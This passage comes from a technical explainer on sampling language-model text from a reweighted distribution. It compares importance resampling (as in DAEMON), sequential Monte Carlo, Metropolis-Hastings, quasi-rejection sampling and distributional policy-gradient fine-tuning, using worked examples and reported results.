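Even when the divergence is large, exp(D(q||p)) candidates may be far too few. One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples is equivalent to texts with 100 independent yes/no features, each present half the time under the proposal and 70% of the time under the target. The divergence is 8.2 nats, so exp(D(q||p)) is about 3,700. But the log-ratio of target to proposal probability has a standard deviation of 3.9, and about half of the target's probability belongs to texts that are more than 3,700 times as probable under the target as under the proposal. SIR would need roughly 180,000 candidates to cover all but about a sixth of the target's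 probability.

In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) showed that, over a series of ever harder problems, the estimated average weight divided by its true value converges to 1 if and only if q(x)/p(x), divided by the number of samples, converges to zero for x drawn from q. When the log-ratio, log(q(x)/p(x)), has an unbounded upper tail, as in a bell curve, the number of samples must exceed exp(D(q||p)) by a factor whose logarithm grows faster than the typical fluctuation of the log-ratio. Chatterjee and Diaconis's earlier bounds did not settle whether the estimate converges when the logarithm of the number of samples is within one such fluctuation of D(q||p).

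The divergence usually grows with the length of the text, so the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with length. At 0.01 nats per token, the simple rule requires about 13 candidates for 256 tokens and 28,000 for 1,024. Balasundaram and Rameshwar find the same scaling for best-of-n, proving that its divergence per token from the reweighted model vanishes for long texts if the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. They assume that each token depends on a fixed number of previous ones and that the score is a sum over neighbouring positions. Metrics such as coherence don't have that form, and the divergence for a whole text can still be large even if it vanishes per token.

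In practice nobody knows D(q||p) in advance. Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest measuring the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, and accepting the sample size if that share is below a threshold such as 1%. With 25 candidates the largest share is at least 4%, so DAEMON could never meet that threshold. The share is still worth monitoring, because if one candidate usually holds nearly all the weight, SIR in effect becomes best-of-n.

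Like the effective sample size, this test can't detect what is missing from the sample. Its inventors give an example in which N outcomes are equally likely under the proposal, but one has just over half of the target's probability.

### Equal averages from different distributions

A sampler can match the human averages without sampling from the projection. In the earlier example, where f counts the loops in a text, the base model produced 0, 1 and 2 loops with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the target average was 0.8. Best-of-two draws two candidates and keeps the one with fewer loops. Both candidates have 2 loops with probability 0.4² = 0.16, and both have at least 1 with probability 0.8² = 0.64, so the kept text averages 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8 loops.

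| Loops in the text | Base model | Projection | Best-of-two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Average | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Best-of-two matches the target average exactly without any coefficient, but it produces too many texts with one loop. Its divergence from the base model is 0.153 nats, compared with 0.139 for the projection. With few candidates, a steeper weighting can also compensate for an incomplete correction, so matching averages in an experiment is weak evidence that the sampler has reached the projection.

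The difference matters most for rare texts. Suppose one kind of text makes up 1% of the projection but only 0.01% of the base model's distribution. With 25 candidates, SIR can raise its share to 0.25% at most. If those texts have ordinary scores on most metrics, the shortfall barely changes those metrics' averages. But it raises the loss on human text, because the sampler gives too little probability to the rarer kinds of human writing.

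### Candidates from a cooled model

DAEMON's main experiments draw candidates at a temperature of 0.97 for Wikipedia and 0.99 for news. Write p_τ for the cooled model. Algorithm 2 still uses the weight exp(−E), so with unlimited candidates its output approaches

p_τ(x) exp(−E(x)) / Z_τ

and not the projection of the base model. Sampling from the projection would require the weight exp(−E(x)) × p(x)/p_τ(x). The program could compute the extra factor, since the base model supplies the next-token probabilities at both temperatures.

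The effect of a small change in temperature compounds over a text. At a temperature of 0.97, a token of probability 1/10,000 loses about 25% relative to a nearly certain one. If two 200-token continuations differ by 50 nats in log-probability (0.25 nats per token), cooling multiplies the ratio of the more probable one's probability to the other's by about 4.7, before the rescaling at each step.

Lowering the temperature for whole texts would fit the theory, since it only adds the text's surprisal to the energy, but DAEMON lowers it for each token separately. The two methods can favour different tokens. In Dai and Du's example, token A leads to a single text of probability 0.4, and token B leads to three texts of probability 0.2 each. At a temperature of 1/2, the token-level method favours B (0.6² against 0.4²), while the whole-text method favours A (0.4² against 3 × 0.2²).

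Cooling also changes the averages that the coefficients have to correct. Algorithm 1, as printed, fits the coefficients to texts sampled from the base model at its original temperature. If cooling raised the looping share of the proposal from 40% to 45%, the old weight of 1/6 would leave 12% of outputs looping in the limit of many candidates, instead of 10%. Fitting on cooled texts would give the right weight, about 1/7.4. The result would then be the projection of the cooled model, and the guarantee would only be that its loss is lower than the cooled model's, which may be higher than the base model's.

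Ji and colleagues use cooling to get more good candidates from a limited budget. This can work well with few candidates. If pure samples contain too much information and resampling from 25 candidates corrects only part of the excess, a slightly cooler proposal can remove the rest. But cooling and resampling balance only at a particular number of candidates, M, so adding more could make the match worse.

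To test robustness, Ji and colleagues searched combinations of M from 10 to 100 and τ from 0.96 to 1, each time choosing the pair that best matched one metric on Wikipedia. Across these choices, average information content ranged from 22.2 to 24.3 (the human average is 23.2) and diversity from 92.2 to 94.1 (human 92.5). They consider this variation very small. It is small compared with the differences between decoding methods, but M and τ evidently still act as tuning settings alongside the fitted coefficients.

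### Separate weights for each prefix

SIR normalises the weights for each prefix separately, but Algorithm 1 fitted the coefficients to texts pooled over all prefixes. Drawing more candidates can't fix this mismatch. In the earlier example, where half of the prefixes are prone to loops, SIR with 25 candidates and the pooled weight of 1/6 returns loops for 42.5% of those prefixes. The overall rate is 21.3%, close to the 20% it approaches as the number of candidates grows.

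The correct weight for separately normalised prefixes, 1/16, gives 11.5% overall with 25 candidates and 10% as the number of candidates goes to infinity. So most of the error comes from the coefficient, and only a little from the finite number of candidates.

The number of candidates needed also depends on the prefix. A prefix that never leads to loops needs only one, since every continuation has the same weight. For a troublesome prefix, all 25 candidates loop in about 0.4% of cases, and the program then has to return a loop. An adaptive sampler could draw more candidates for troublesome prefixes, but Algorithm 2 uses the same M for every prefix.

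### What the candidates cost

Ji and colleagues timed the methods with GPT-2 XL on a Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, generating one completion of up to 256 tokens at a time:

| Method | Seconds per completion |
| --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 9.33 |
| Top-k sampling | 9.34 |
| Nucleus sampling | 10.54 |
| Contrastive search | 11.82 |
| Contrastive decoding | 12.10 |
| DAEMON, 25 candidates | 12.58 |

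DAEMON generates 25 times as many tokens as greedy decoding but takes 1.35 times as long. This is possible because a GPU generating a single text spends much of its time reading the model's parameters from memory, and it can use each read for all 25 candidates.

The measurement therefore applies to a machine with spare capacity. A busy server already uses that capacity to generate texts for many users at once, so generating 25 candidates per user could take close to 25 times as much computation as generating one. It also takes more memory. At 16-bit precision, GPT-2 XL's stored attention data take up about 2 gigabytes for 25 texts of 256 tokens, compared with 0.08 gigabytes for one.

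The comparison omits two drawbacks. The program can't show any text until it has generated and scored every candidate, whereas a method that commits to each token can display it immediately. The information-content metric always uses GPT-2 XL to score text, so when the base model is OPT-6.7B, the program also has to run GPT-2 XL over all 25 candidates.

Ji and colleagues varied M with the temperature fixed at 1. As M grew, latency rose and the averages generally moved closer to the human ones. Token repetition and coherence converged faster than diversity and information content. The researchers chose 25 candidates and a temperature slightly below 1 as a compromise between accuracy and speed. SIR uses as much computation on a candidate that starts looping after 20 tokens as on the one it returns, which is the main inefficiency that resampling during generation is meant to remove.

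## Sampling by stepwise reweighting, Markov chains and rejection

SIR completes all its candidates before scoring them. Other samplers can score texts while they are incomplete, revise a finished text, or draw texts one at a time and stop at the first that passes a random test. These alternatives do not require the normalising constant Z.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) extends many partial texts in parallel and periodically replaces the unpromising ones with copies of the promising ones. Statisticians call the partial texts particles. A function g, the guide, gives each one a positive score for how promising it is. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, use guides that they call twist functions. In its simplest form, the algorithm takes a prefix and a number of particles M:

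1. Start M continuations of the prefix, each with weight 1.
2. Extend each by one token drawn from the base model.
3. Multiply its weight by g(text with the new token) / g(text without it).
4. Draw M particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probability proportional to weight, and reset the weights to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. At the last token, use exp(−E(x)) in place of g(text with the new token), and return one text with probability proportional to its weight.

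Many programs carry out step 4 only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, because each resampling loses some variety.

The guide values in step 3 cancel over a whole text, leaving exp(−E(x)) divided by a constant. Without resampling, SMC is therefore the same as SIR. With resampling, the output still approaches the reweighted model as M grows, though a poor guide can make this very slow.

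The final correction matters because reweighting each token separately can produce a very different distribution than reweighting whole texts. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that suit both. They scored 200 completions by multiplying the two whole-text probabilities, and again by multiplying the next-token probabilities and rescaling at every step. The correlation with GPT-2's probabilities after a prompt that asked for a physicist and author was 0.958 for the whole-text scores and 0.090 for the stepwise scores. The stepwise method overrated "a great guy" and underrated "Carl Sagan" because "a" is a likely next word after either prompt.

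### The ideal guide and its substitutes

The ideal guide is ψ, the expected final weight of a partial text, which an exact token-by-token correction would also need. It satisfies the recursion

ψ(x₁ … x_t) = Σ p(v | x₁ … x_t) ψ(x₁ … x_t v)

where the sum runs over every possible next token v.

In the earlier example, where 70% of continuations loop after token A and 10% after token B, the ideal guide is 0.417 after A and 0.917 after B. With 16 particles, about 8 take each token, and after resampling about 5 begin with A and 11 with B. On average, 4.6 of the 16 finished texts loop, compared with 6.4 under SIR, so the final weights have less to correct. With these weights, the looping share approaches 10% as the number of particles grows.

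Since ψ is intractable, programs approximate it. One way is to have the base model finish each partial text a few times and average exp(−E) over these completions, called rollouts. The estimate is unbiased but noisy. With two rollouts after A, it is 1/6 about half the time, which is less than half the true value. Rollouts also take a lot of compute, so it makes sense to run them only every few dozen or few hundred tokens. Zhao and colleagues instead train a network to predict the guide, which moves most of the computation from generation to training.

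A substitute that needs less computation is to score the text so far, but how well this works depends on the metric. It works best for repetition, because later tokens cannot undo a repeat. If 30 of the first 99 2-grams in a 256-token text are repeats, the final SEQ-REP-2 will be at least 30/255, or 11.8 on its scale of 0 to 100. Information content also builds up gradually, since its logarithm is an average of surprisals over the tokens. Coherence is much harder to predict because it depends on one embedding of the complete continuation. An embedding of the first 20 tokens mainly indicates whether the text began on topic, not whether it will drift.

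*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo and Small Language Models* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate scores for such properties. The goal was for a tutoring model to use particular constructions, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". A simple pattern search rewards partial sentences that contain "enjoy", and a full grammatical parser checks only the finished text. This raised a 0.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 58% to 98%. The same division would suit DAEMON, with repetition and information content guiding the sampling and all nine metrics determining the final weight.

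### What SMC guarantees

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound the total variation distance between SMC's output and its target. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of texts. For texts of H tokens it is at most

H × √(C(1 + δ)/M)

Here C is the largest factor by which a single token can raise the ideal guide, and δ bounds the error of the approximate guide, measured by the chi-squared divergence between the ideal and approximate distributions of partial texts. In the looping example, C can't exceed 6 because ψ always lies between 1/6 and 1.

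If C and δ stay fixed as texts get longer, the number of particles that this bound requires grows with the square of the length, whereas the number SIR requires usually grows exponentially. But the bound is too loose for choosing M. Even with a perfect guide and C = 2, the bound requires 13 million particles to guarantee a distance of 0.1 for 256 tokens.

Length does matter to some extent, however. Golowich and colleagues prove that SMC can need on the order of √H particles even with a perfect guide. With such a guide, a single particle is enough if the program draws each token with probability proportional to p times ψ. SMC can need more because resampling keeps or drops each particle according to its weight relative to the others. They avoid this by accepting or rejecting each extension separately.

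They also prove that if the guide may be wrong by a constant factor, any method that ignores later guide values needs at least log H / (4 log log H) particles for very long texts. This bound is only 1.3 at a million tokens, so the result matters more for theory than for practice.

### Experiments with whole-text rewards

To test whether SMC reaches its target, Golowich and colleagues chose a target that they could also sample directly. The base distribution was Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answering one prompt, and the target was the same model answering another. The weight of a complete text was the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts. In one test, they ran SMC 200 times with each of 50 guides of varying accuracy, using 32 particles and texts of 64 tokens. They compared average log-probabilities of the output with those of true target samples. The error was larger for less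 accurate guides, as the theory predicts. In another test, SMC came closer to the target than best-of-n at every number of particles from 2 to 128.

Most applications measure task performance instead. In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) aimed to sample texts in proportion to the base model's probability of the whole text, raised to the fourth power and multiplied by a reward. They used 16 particles and resampled after each block of 512 tokens for mathematics and science, or 64 for code. After resampling, they tried to replace the last block of low-reward duplicates, using two rollouts to judge each replacement. The table gives the share of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B.

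| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Best-of-n | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.2% |
| SMC without lookahead | 71.0% | 78.7% | 32.3% |
| SMC with lookahead and replacement | 79.0% | 87.8% | 38.4% |

The last two rows use the same reward, so the difference between their scores is the best evidence that looking ahead helps. The programming scores need more caution because the reward came partly from running unit tests, and HumanEval also grades answers with unit tests.

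These numbers don't show that the output follows the target distribution. The algorithm weights its particles for one distribution and accepts replacements according to another, so it isn't clear which distribution the output should follow. Accuracy is also a poor proxy for matching the target. On ten mathematics problems, Golowich and colleagues found that guides further from the ideal often led to more correct answers. Only tests of the first kind are informative for a method like DAEMON, which is meant to match a distribution.

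A common failure of SMC is loss of variety. All the surviving particles may descend from one partial text that the guide scored too highly early on, so they share the same opening. A program can detect this by counting surviving ancestors and tracking the effective sample size.

Zhao and colleagues offer a stronger check. The product of the average weights at each resampling step is an unbiased estimate of Z, so the expected value of its logarithm is a lower bound on log Z. If an exact sample from the target is available, it gives an upper bound too. The gap between the expected bounds is an upper limit on the KL divergence between the sampler's output and the target, in either direction.

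### Markov chains that revise a text

Markov chain methods start with a complete text and repeatedly propose a change, which they accept or reject at random. Write r(x′|x) for the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x, and a(x→x′) for the probability of accepting it. The reweighted model q stays unchanged by such a step if the flow of probability between every two texts is the same in both directions:

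q(x) r(x′|x) a(x→x′) = q(x′) r(x|x′) a(x′→x)

This condition, known as detailed balance, fixes only the ratio of the two acceptance probabilities. The Metropolis-Hastings rule makes both as large as possible by setting the larger one to 1:

a(x→x′) = min(1, q(x′) r(x|x′) / (q(x) r(x′|x)))

Substituting q(x) = p(x) exp(−E(x))/Z puts 1/Z in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels:

a(x→x′) = min(1, p(x′) exp(−E(x′)) r(x|x′) / (p(x) exp(−E(x)) r(x′|x)))

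If the chain can also get from any text to any other and doesn't cycle, its distribution converges to q from every starting point. The mixing time is the number of steps until the distribution is within a chosen total variation distance of q.

The simplest proposal ignores the current text and draws a new one from the base model. Then r(x′|x) = p(x′), the base probabilities cancel too, and the acceptance probability is min(1, exp(E(x) − E(x′))). In the looping example, the chain always moves from a looping text to an ordinary one and accepts the reverse move one time in six. Each step reduces the excess of loops over the 10% target to a third of what it was:

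| Texts drawn | Looping share, SIR | Looping share, Metropolis-Hastings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 22.9% | 20% |
| 5 | 13.2% | 10.4% |
| 25 | 10.5% | 10.0% |

Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026) prove in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* that, with the same number of draws, this chain's output is never further from the target than SIR's. The result holds for every f-divergence, including total variation and KL divergence in both directions, and it covers targets of the form p(x)exp(−E(x)). In small test problems where they could compute the output distributions exactly, the first step alone removed about 70% to 95% of the initial divergence. In three of five settings, nine draws with Metropolis-Hastings beat 51 with SIR.

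DAEMON could therefore get closer to its target with the same 25 candidates and the same weights by running through the candidates in order with the acceptance rule instead of choosing one in proportion to weight. Large corrections would still need many candidates. Kurennoy and colleagues show that as the log-ratio of target to proposal probability varies more, as it can in longer texts, both methods approach the same error. In that limit, no rule for choosing among the same number of candidates can do better.

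### Small edits, rewrites and gradients

A chain can also edit the current text instead of starting afresh, and the smallest edit replaces one token. *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models (2026)* describes a chain that picks a random position and redraws its token with a model that predicts missing words. If every token always has positive probability, the chain has a unique limiting distribution. Making that limit the reweighted model requires adding the Metropolis-Hastings rule.

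A Markov chain that edits one token at a time often gets stuck. To turn "How are you?" into "How art thou?", the chain must pass through "How art you?", which it will probably reject. This example comes from *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (Forristal, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023). Their sampler prompts a language model to paraphrase the whole sentence at each step, so it can change several words together and change the sentence's length.

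Forristal and colleagues tested the rewriting chain on a target that allowed exact sampling: a prompted LLaMA-7B paraphrasing a 13-token sentence. After 10 steps, the rewriting chain's average energy was closer to that of 1,000 exact samples than the single-token chain's was after 130 steps. But matching average energy doesn't prove that the whole distribution matches. They also changed the acceptance ratio, because the paraphrasing model often returned the sentence unaltered. They acknowledge that the usual guarantee requires detailed balance, which this change breaks.

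Another kind of proposal keeps the beginning of the text and regenerates everything after a random cut. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses this proposal for text that must follow a grammar. If the base model regenerates the text and all texts have the same length, the acceptance probability again reduces to min(1, exp(E(x) − E(x′))). A late cut preserves a good opening, but the chain can remove a fault near the start only by cutting before it.

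According to *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), the mixing time can be exponentially large for long texts. To address this, its method samples from a series of intermediate distributions, using the text sampled from each one to start the next chain.

Gradient-based methods try to find better edits by computing how the energy would change as the tokens' numerical representations move. Du, Amini and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, examined three such samplers, COLD, MuCoLa and SVS, and found that in general none converges to its stated target. The samplers treat token representations as points in a continuous space, although only finitely many of those points correspond to tokens.

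Du and colleagues tested samplers on a toy language with two tokens, for which they could compute the correct distribution. COLD's limiting distribution was far from it. MuCoLa's was close for some step sizes but never equal, and SVS's was correct only because the toy language is symmetric. Du and colleagues' own samplers use the gradient to choose among actual tokens and then apply the Metropolis-Hastings rule, which guarantees that the limiting distribution is correct. These samplers generally produced more fluent text and met the control targets better.

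DAEMON could make little use of gradients because seven of its nine metrics are based on counts of repeated tokens or n-grams, which don't change when a token's representation shifts slightly.

A chain can accept many edits without having converged, because it may be moving among similar texts and never reaching another large group of texts. The convergence theorem doesn't help detect this, and running several chains from different starting texts helps only if they begin in different groups.

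### Rejection sampling with an adjustable bound

Rejection sampling draws texts from the base model and accepts each text x with probability exp(−E(x))/β, where β is at least as large as the greatest weight exp(−E(x)) of any text. The first accepted text is an exact sample from the reweighted model.

In the looping example, the greatest weight is 1, so we can set β = 1. The program then accepts every ordinary text and one looping text in six. The overall acceptance rate is 0.6 + 0.4/6 = 2/3, so an exact sample takes 1.5 draws on average. SIR with 25 candidates needs far more draws and still returns slightly too many loops.

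The number of texts drawn in rejection sampling also depends on the prefix. In the earlier example of loop-prone prefixes, with the correct weight of 1/16, the acceptance rate is 0.2 + 0.8/16 = 1/4 for a prefix that leads to loops 80% of the time and 1 for one that never does. The program therefore draws an average of four texts for the first kind of prefix and one for the second, and exactly 10% of all accepted texts loop.

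Rejection sampling requires an upper bound β on the weights, but with nine metrics the greatest weight is hard to determine and may belong to a text that almost never occurs. If coherence had a coefficient of −0.1, for instance, a text with the maximum score of 100 would weigh 43 times as much as one with the human average of 62.3. With a β large enough for the first text, the program would reject the second nearly every time.

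Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, drop the requirement that β exceed every weight. Their quasi-rejection sampler draws x from a proposal r and accepts it with probability

min(1, p(x) exp(−E(x)) / (β r(x)))

The output is then proportional to the smaller of p(x)exp(−E(x)) and β r(x). In effect, the sampler caps every importance weight at β. If Z_β is the sum of this smaller quantity over all texts, the acceptance rate is Z_β/β. Raising β brings the output closer to the target but lowers the acceptance rate. With the base model as the proposal, the looping example gives:

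| β | Acceptance rate | Looping share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/6 | 100% | 40% |
| 1/2 | 73.3% | 18.2% |
| 0.8 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 10% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 10% |

Above β = 1, the program only wastes draws.

Eikema and colleagues prove that the total variation distance from the target is at most the target's share of texts with importance weights above β. This bound can be very loose. At β = 1/2 it is 0.9, while the true distance is 0.082. Fortunately, a program can estimate the distance itself from N proposal draws. Let w_i be the importance weights, c_i the same weights capped at β, and w̄ and c̄ their averages. The estimate is

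½ × (1/N) Σ |w_i/w̄ − c_i/c̄|

For ten texts, four of which loop, the estimated distance is 0.082, which is correct. A developer can therefore plot estimated distance against acceptance rate and choose β before generating any text for users.

In one demonstration, the target and proposal were Poisson distributions with means 11 and 10. The ratio of target to proposal has no upper limit, so ordinary rejection sampling is impossible. Quasi-rejection sampling still brought the distance to the target below 0.0001 while accepting a quarter of the draws. Eikema and colleagues also applied the method to GPT-2, for example to generate biographies only of scientists, half of them women. For text, they stress the value of a good proposal, such as the base model with a helpful prompt or a network trained to imitate the target. Their sampler produced much better text than Markov chains that make local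 edits, with similar computation.

Like the effective sample size, the estimate can't reveal what is missing from the sample. If none of the ten proposal texts loops, the estimate is zero for every β, even though at β = 1/6 the sampler would return looping texts 40% of the time.

### How hard exact sampling can be

Complexity theory shows that an efficient general method for computing the exact token-by-token correction is unlikely to exist. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) considers the simple condition that a text have exactly L tokens. It constructs a model that writes m random bits and then stops if they satisfy a given logical formula. Otherwise, the model writes one more token before stopping. If L = m + 1, counting the end marker, the probability that a text meets the condition is the number of solutions to the formula divided by 2^m. Computing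 this probability exactly is therefore as hard as counting the solutions, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

The same argument applies to soft constraints. If texts of the right length have weight 1 and all others have weight 1/6, then Z = P + (1 − P)/6, where P is the probability of the right length. Anyone who could compute Z could solve for P.

Exact sampling can be easy even when computing Z exactly is hard. In this soft case, rejection sampling needs at most six draws on average, because every text has at least a one-in-six chance of acceptance. Under the strict condition, a formula with a single solution would make the acceptance rate 1/2^m. Some strict conditions are also easy. A fixed opening requires no correction, and if both the model and the condition need only a limited memory of the past, dynamic programming can compute the probabilities efficiently.

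Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, study how the order of writing affects the difficulty of sampling. A program can easily choose some prime numbers and then write their product in front of them. If it must write the product first, without remembering the primes, it has to factor the product before it can continue. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which cryptography relies), some distributions are hard to sample left to right even though they are easy to sample in another order. No efficient guide can be perfect for such a target, because it would make left-to-right sampling easy. The same limit applies to any left-to-right model trained to imitate the target. These are worst cases, and neither paper establishes that metrics like DAEMON's are that hard.

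### Choosing a sampler

For small corrections, quasi-rejection is a good first choice because it takes little compute and its error can be estimated. If the number of texts per request must stay fixed, Metropolis-Hastings with fresh drafts is at least as accurate as SIR. SMC is worth the extra complexity when the correction is large and partial texts contain enough information for a useful guide.

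| Sampler | Cost per returned text | Bias | Signs of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SMC | M texts, plus the guide | Shrinks as M grows, slowly with a poor guide | Few surviving ancestors, or a wide gap between the bounds on log Z |
| Metropolis-Hastings, fresh drafts | M texts | Shrinks as M grows, never worse than SIR | One draft with nearly all the weight |
| Metropolis-Hastings, edits | One proposal and its scoring per step, for many steps | Vanishes eventually, after an unknown number of steps | Disagreement between chains, which may not appear |
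| Quasi-rejection | 1 / acceptance rate texts on average | None if β exceeds every weight | A large estimated distance, or very few acceptances |

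## Training a model to produce the reweighted distribution

Every sampler described so far repeats its work for each request. A service that answers many requests can instead fine-tune an ordinary language model once, until its samples follow the reweighted distribution. This trained model, the student, then writes one text per request, token by token, using about as much computation as the base model.

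The student's next-token probabilities have to include the correction, because computing it during generation takes too much computation. In the earlier example, where 70% of continuations loop after token A and 10% after token B, the student must choose A with probability 0.31 instead of 0.5, without sampling any continuations. Dai and Du similarly describe autoregressive models in general as learning to account for the sum over all possible endings, but no longer having an explicit energy for the whole text.

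### The distributional policy gradient

Write π for the student and P(x) = p(x) exp(−E(x)) for the reweighted model before normalisation, so that q(x) = P(x)/Z. The distributional policy gradient, from *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019), minimises D(q||π). ("Policy" is the name in reinforcement learning for a model that chooses actions, which here are tokens.) The only part of D(q||π) that depends on the student is −Σ q(x) log π(x), so training should move the student's parameters in the direction

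Σ q(x) ∇log π(x)

where ∇log π(x) is the change in parameters that raises the log-probability of x fastest. If we had texts from q, this would be ordinary supervised training. Since we don't, we draw texts from a proposal r and correct for the difference with importance weights:

Σ q(x) ∇log π(x) = (1/Z) Σ r(x) × (P(x)/r(x)) × ∇log π(x)

The algorithm draws a text from r, computes its weight P(x)/r(x), and raises the text's log-probability under the student by an amount proportional to that weight. The unknown Z only rescales the step size.

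When the proposal is the base model, the weight is just exp(−E(x)). In the looping example, where 40% of the base model's texts loop and the target is 10%, the student trains on the base model's own texts, and a looping text counts one sixth as much as any other. Suppose the student's only adjustable parameter is the log-odds of looping, and its current looping share is s. The average push on that parameter is

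0.4 × (1/6) × (1 − s) − 0.6 × s = (2/3) × (0.1 − s)

This is negative while the student loops too often and zero when s is exactly 10%.

The division by r(x) is essential because it lowers a text's weight as the student produces that text more often. Khalifa and colleagues also trained a model with P(x) as an ordinary reward, which is equivalent to sampling from the student without the division. A model maximises the average P(x) by writing only the text with the highest P(x). In one test that called for very positive text, all 10,000 samples from this model were the same sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism.

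The weights are never negative, so each update raises the probability of whatever text the program drew, even one that the student already produces too often. Such a text becomes rarer only because others rise more, which makes training noisy. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, borrowed a remedy from reinforcement learning, which is to subtract a baseline. If the program samples from the student, the weight becomes

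P(x)/π(x) − Z

Subtracting the baseline Z leaves the average update unchanged. At the start of training in the looping example, looping texts have a weight of 1/6 − 2/3 = −1/2 and the others have 1 − 2/3 = +1/3. Once the student matches the target, P(x)/π(x) equals Z for every text, so every update is zero, whereas without the baseline the updates would only average to zero.

Korbak and colleagues tested the baseline on GPT-2 small, requiring every text to contain the word "amazing". With the baseline and batches of 256 texts, the student needed about a million samples before half of its texts contained the word. Without the baseline, it never reached half at this batch size.

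Resampling from 25 candidates generates 24 more texts per answer than a student does. If we count only generated texts, training a student on a million samples therefore takes less computation than resampling after roughly 42,000 answers. The gradient computations raise this break-even point.

### Replacing the proposal during training

The base model is a poor proposal when the target requires something rare. If one in 10,000 of its texts contains a required word, about four out of five batches of 2,048 texts contain no example, and the student learns nothing from them. Once the student uses the word in 10% of its texts, a batch drawn from the student contains about 200 examples.

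Khalifa and colleagues therefore start with the base model as the proposal and replace it with a copy of the student whenever the student is closer to the target. The 2019 version of the algorithm judged closeness by the loss on held-out texts, but no such texts exist when the target is only a formula. Khalifa and colleagues instead estimate the divergence from the weighted samples:

D(q||π) = −log Z + (1/Z) × average over r of (P(x)/r(x)) × log(P(x)/π(x))

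Averaging P(x)/r(x) over all the samples drawn so far gives an estimate of Z. Replacing π with r in the formula for D(q||π) gives D(q||r). Subtracting one divergence from the other cancels log Z, and 1/Z only scales the difference, so an error in Z can't change which model appears closer to q.

In tests with the words "US", "Paris" and "Vampire", which occur in roughly one in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of GPT-2's texts, training converged much faster with the adaptive step than with a fixed proposal. The advantage grew with the rarity of the word. Using total variation distance instead of KL divergence to compare the models made little difference. The step should matter much less for a mild correction such as the looping example, because the base model already produces many useful texts.

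### Results on biographies

For constraints on averages, Khalifa and colleagues used a GPT-2 that had been trained further on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of its biographies were about women. The first experiment had a single target of 50% women, and the second set targets for four professions at once:

| Biographies | Before | Target | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
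| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

(The text of the paper differs slightly from its table in places, giving 35.6% for women, for example.) The student came close to the targets that called for a decrease but fell well short of those that called for an increase. Four more experiments required every biography to be about one profession and half of them to be about women:

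| Profession | Share before | Share after (target 100%) | Women after (target 50%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sports | 17.5% | 92.9% | 31.9% |
| Art | 11.4% | 88.6% | 36.6% |
| Business | 10.1% | 82.4% | 37.7% |
| Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

Part of the shortfall may come from the target distribution rather than the student. Fitting of the coefficients stopped once the squared error reached 0.01, which could have left the target at only 40% women. A student that reached 36.7% may therefore have come close to the distribution it was trained on. The stopping rule can't explain the whole miss for science, where 20 points is a squared error of 0.04. Training may also have ended too early. In separate experiments with requirements that every text had to meet, the share of texts meeting them was still rising when training stopped after 30,000 steps.

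### Two losses for calibration

Smith and colleagues proposed two other ways to train the student. Both require only sampling from the student and computing each sample's probability and the gradient of that probability. The metrics need not be differentiable, which suits DAEMON.

CGM-relax (CGM stands for "calibrating generative models") does without fitted coefficients. It adds the squared violation of the constraints to the divergence from the base model:

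L_relax = Σ_k (average of f_k under π − F_k)² + λ D(π||p)

A program estimates the first term from a batch of M texts, and random variation makes the estimated squared gap too large on average. If exactly 10% of a student's texts loop and the target is 10%, the true gap is zero, but the average squared gap in batches of 100 is 0.1 × 0.9/100 = 0.0009. Smith and colleagues subtract the sample variance divided by M to remove this bias.

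If π could be any distribution, the minimum of this loss would again be an exponential reweighting of the base model. Setting the slope to zero, as in the original derivation, gives the coefficients

μ_k = (2/λ) × (average of f_k under π − F_k)

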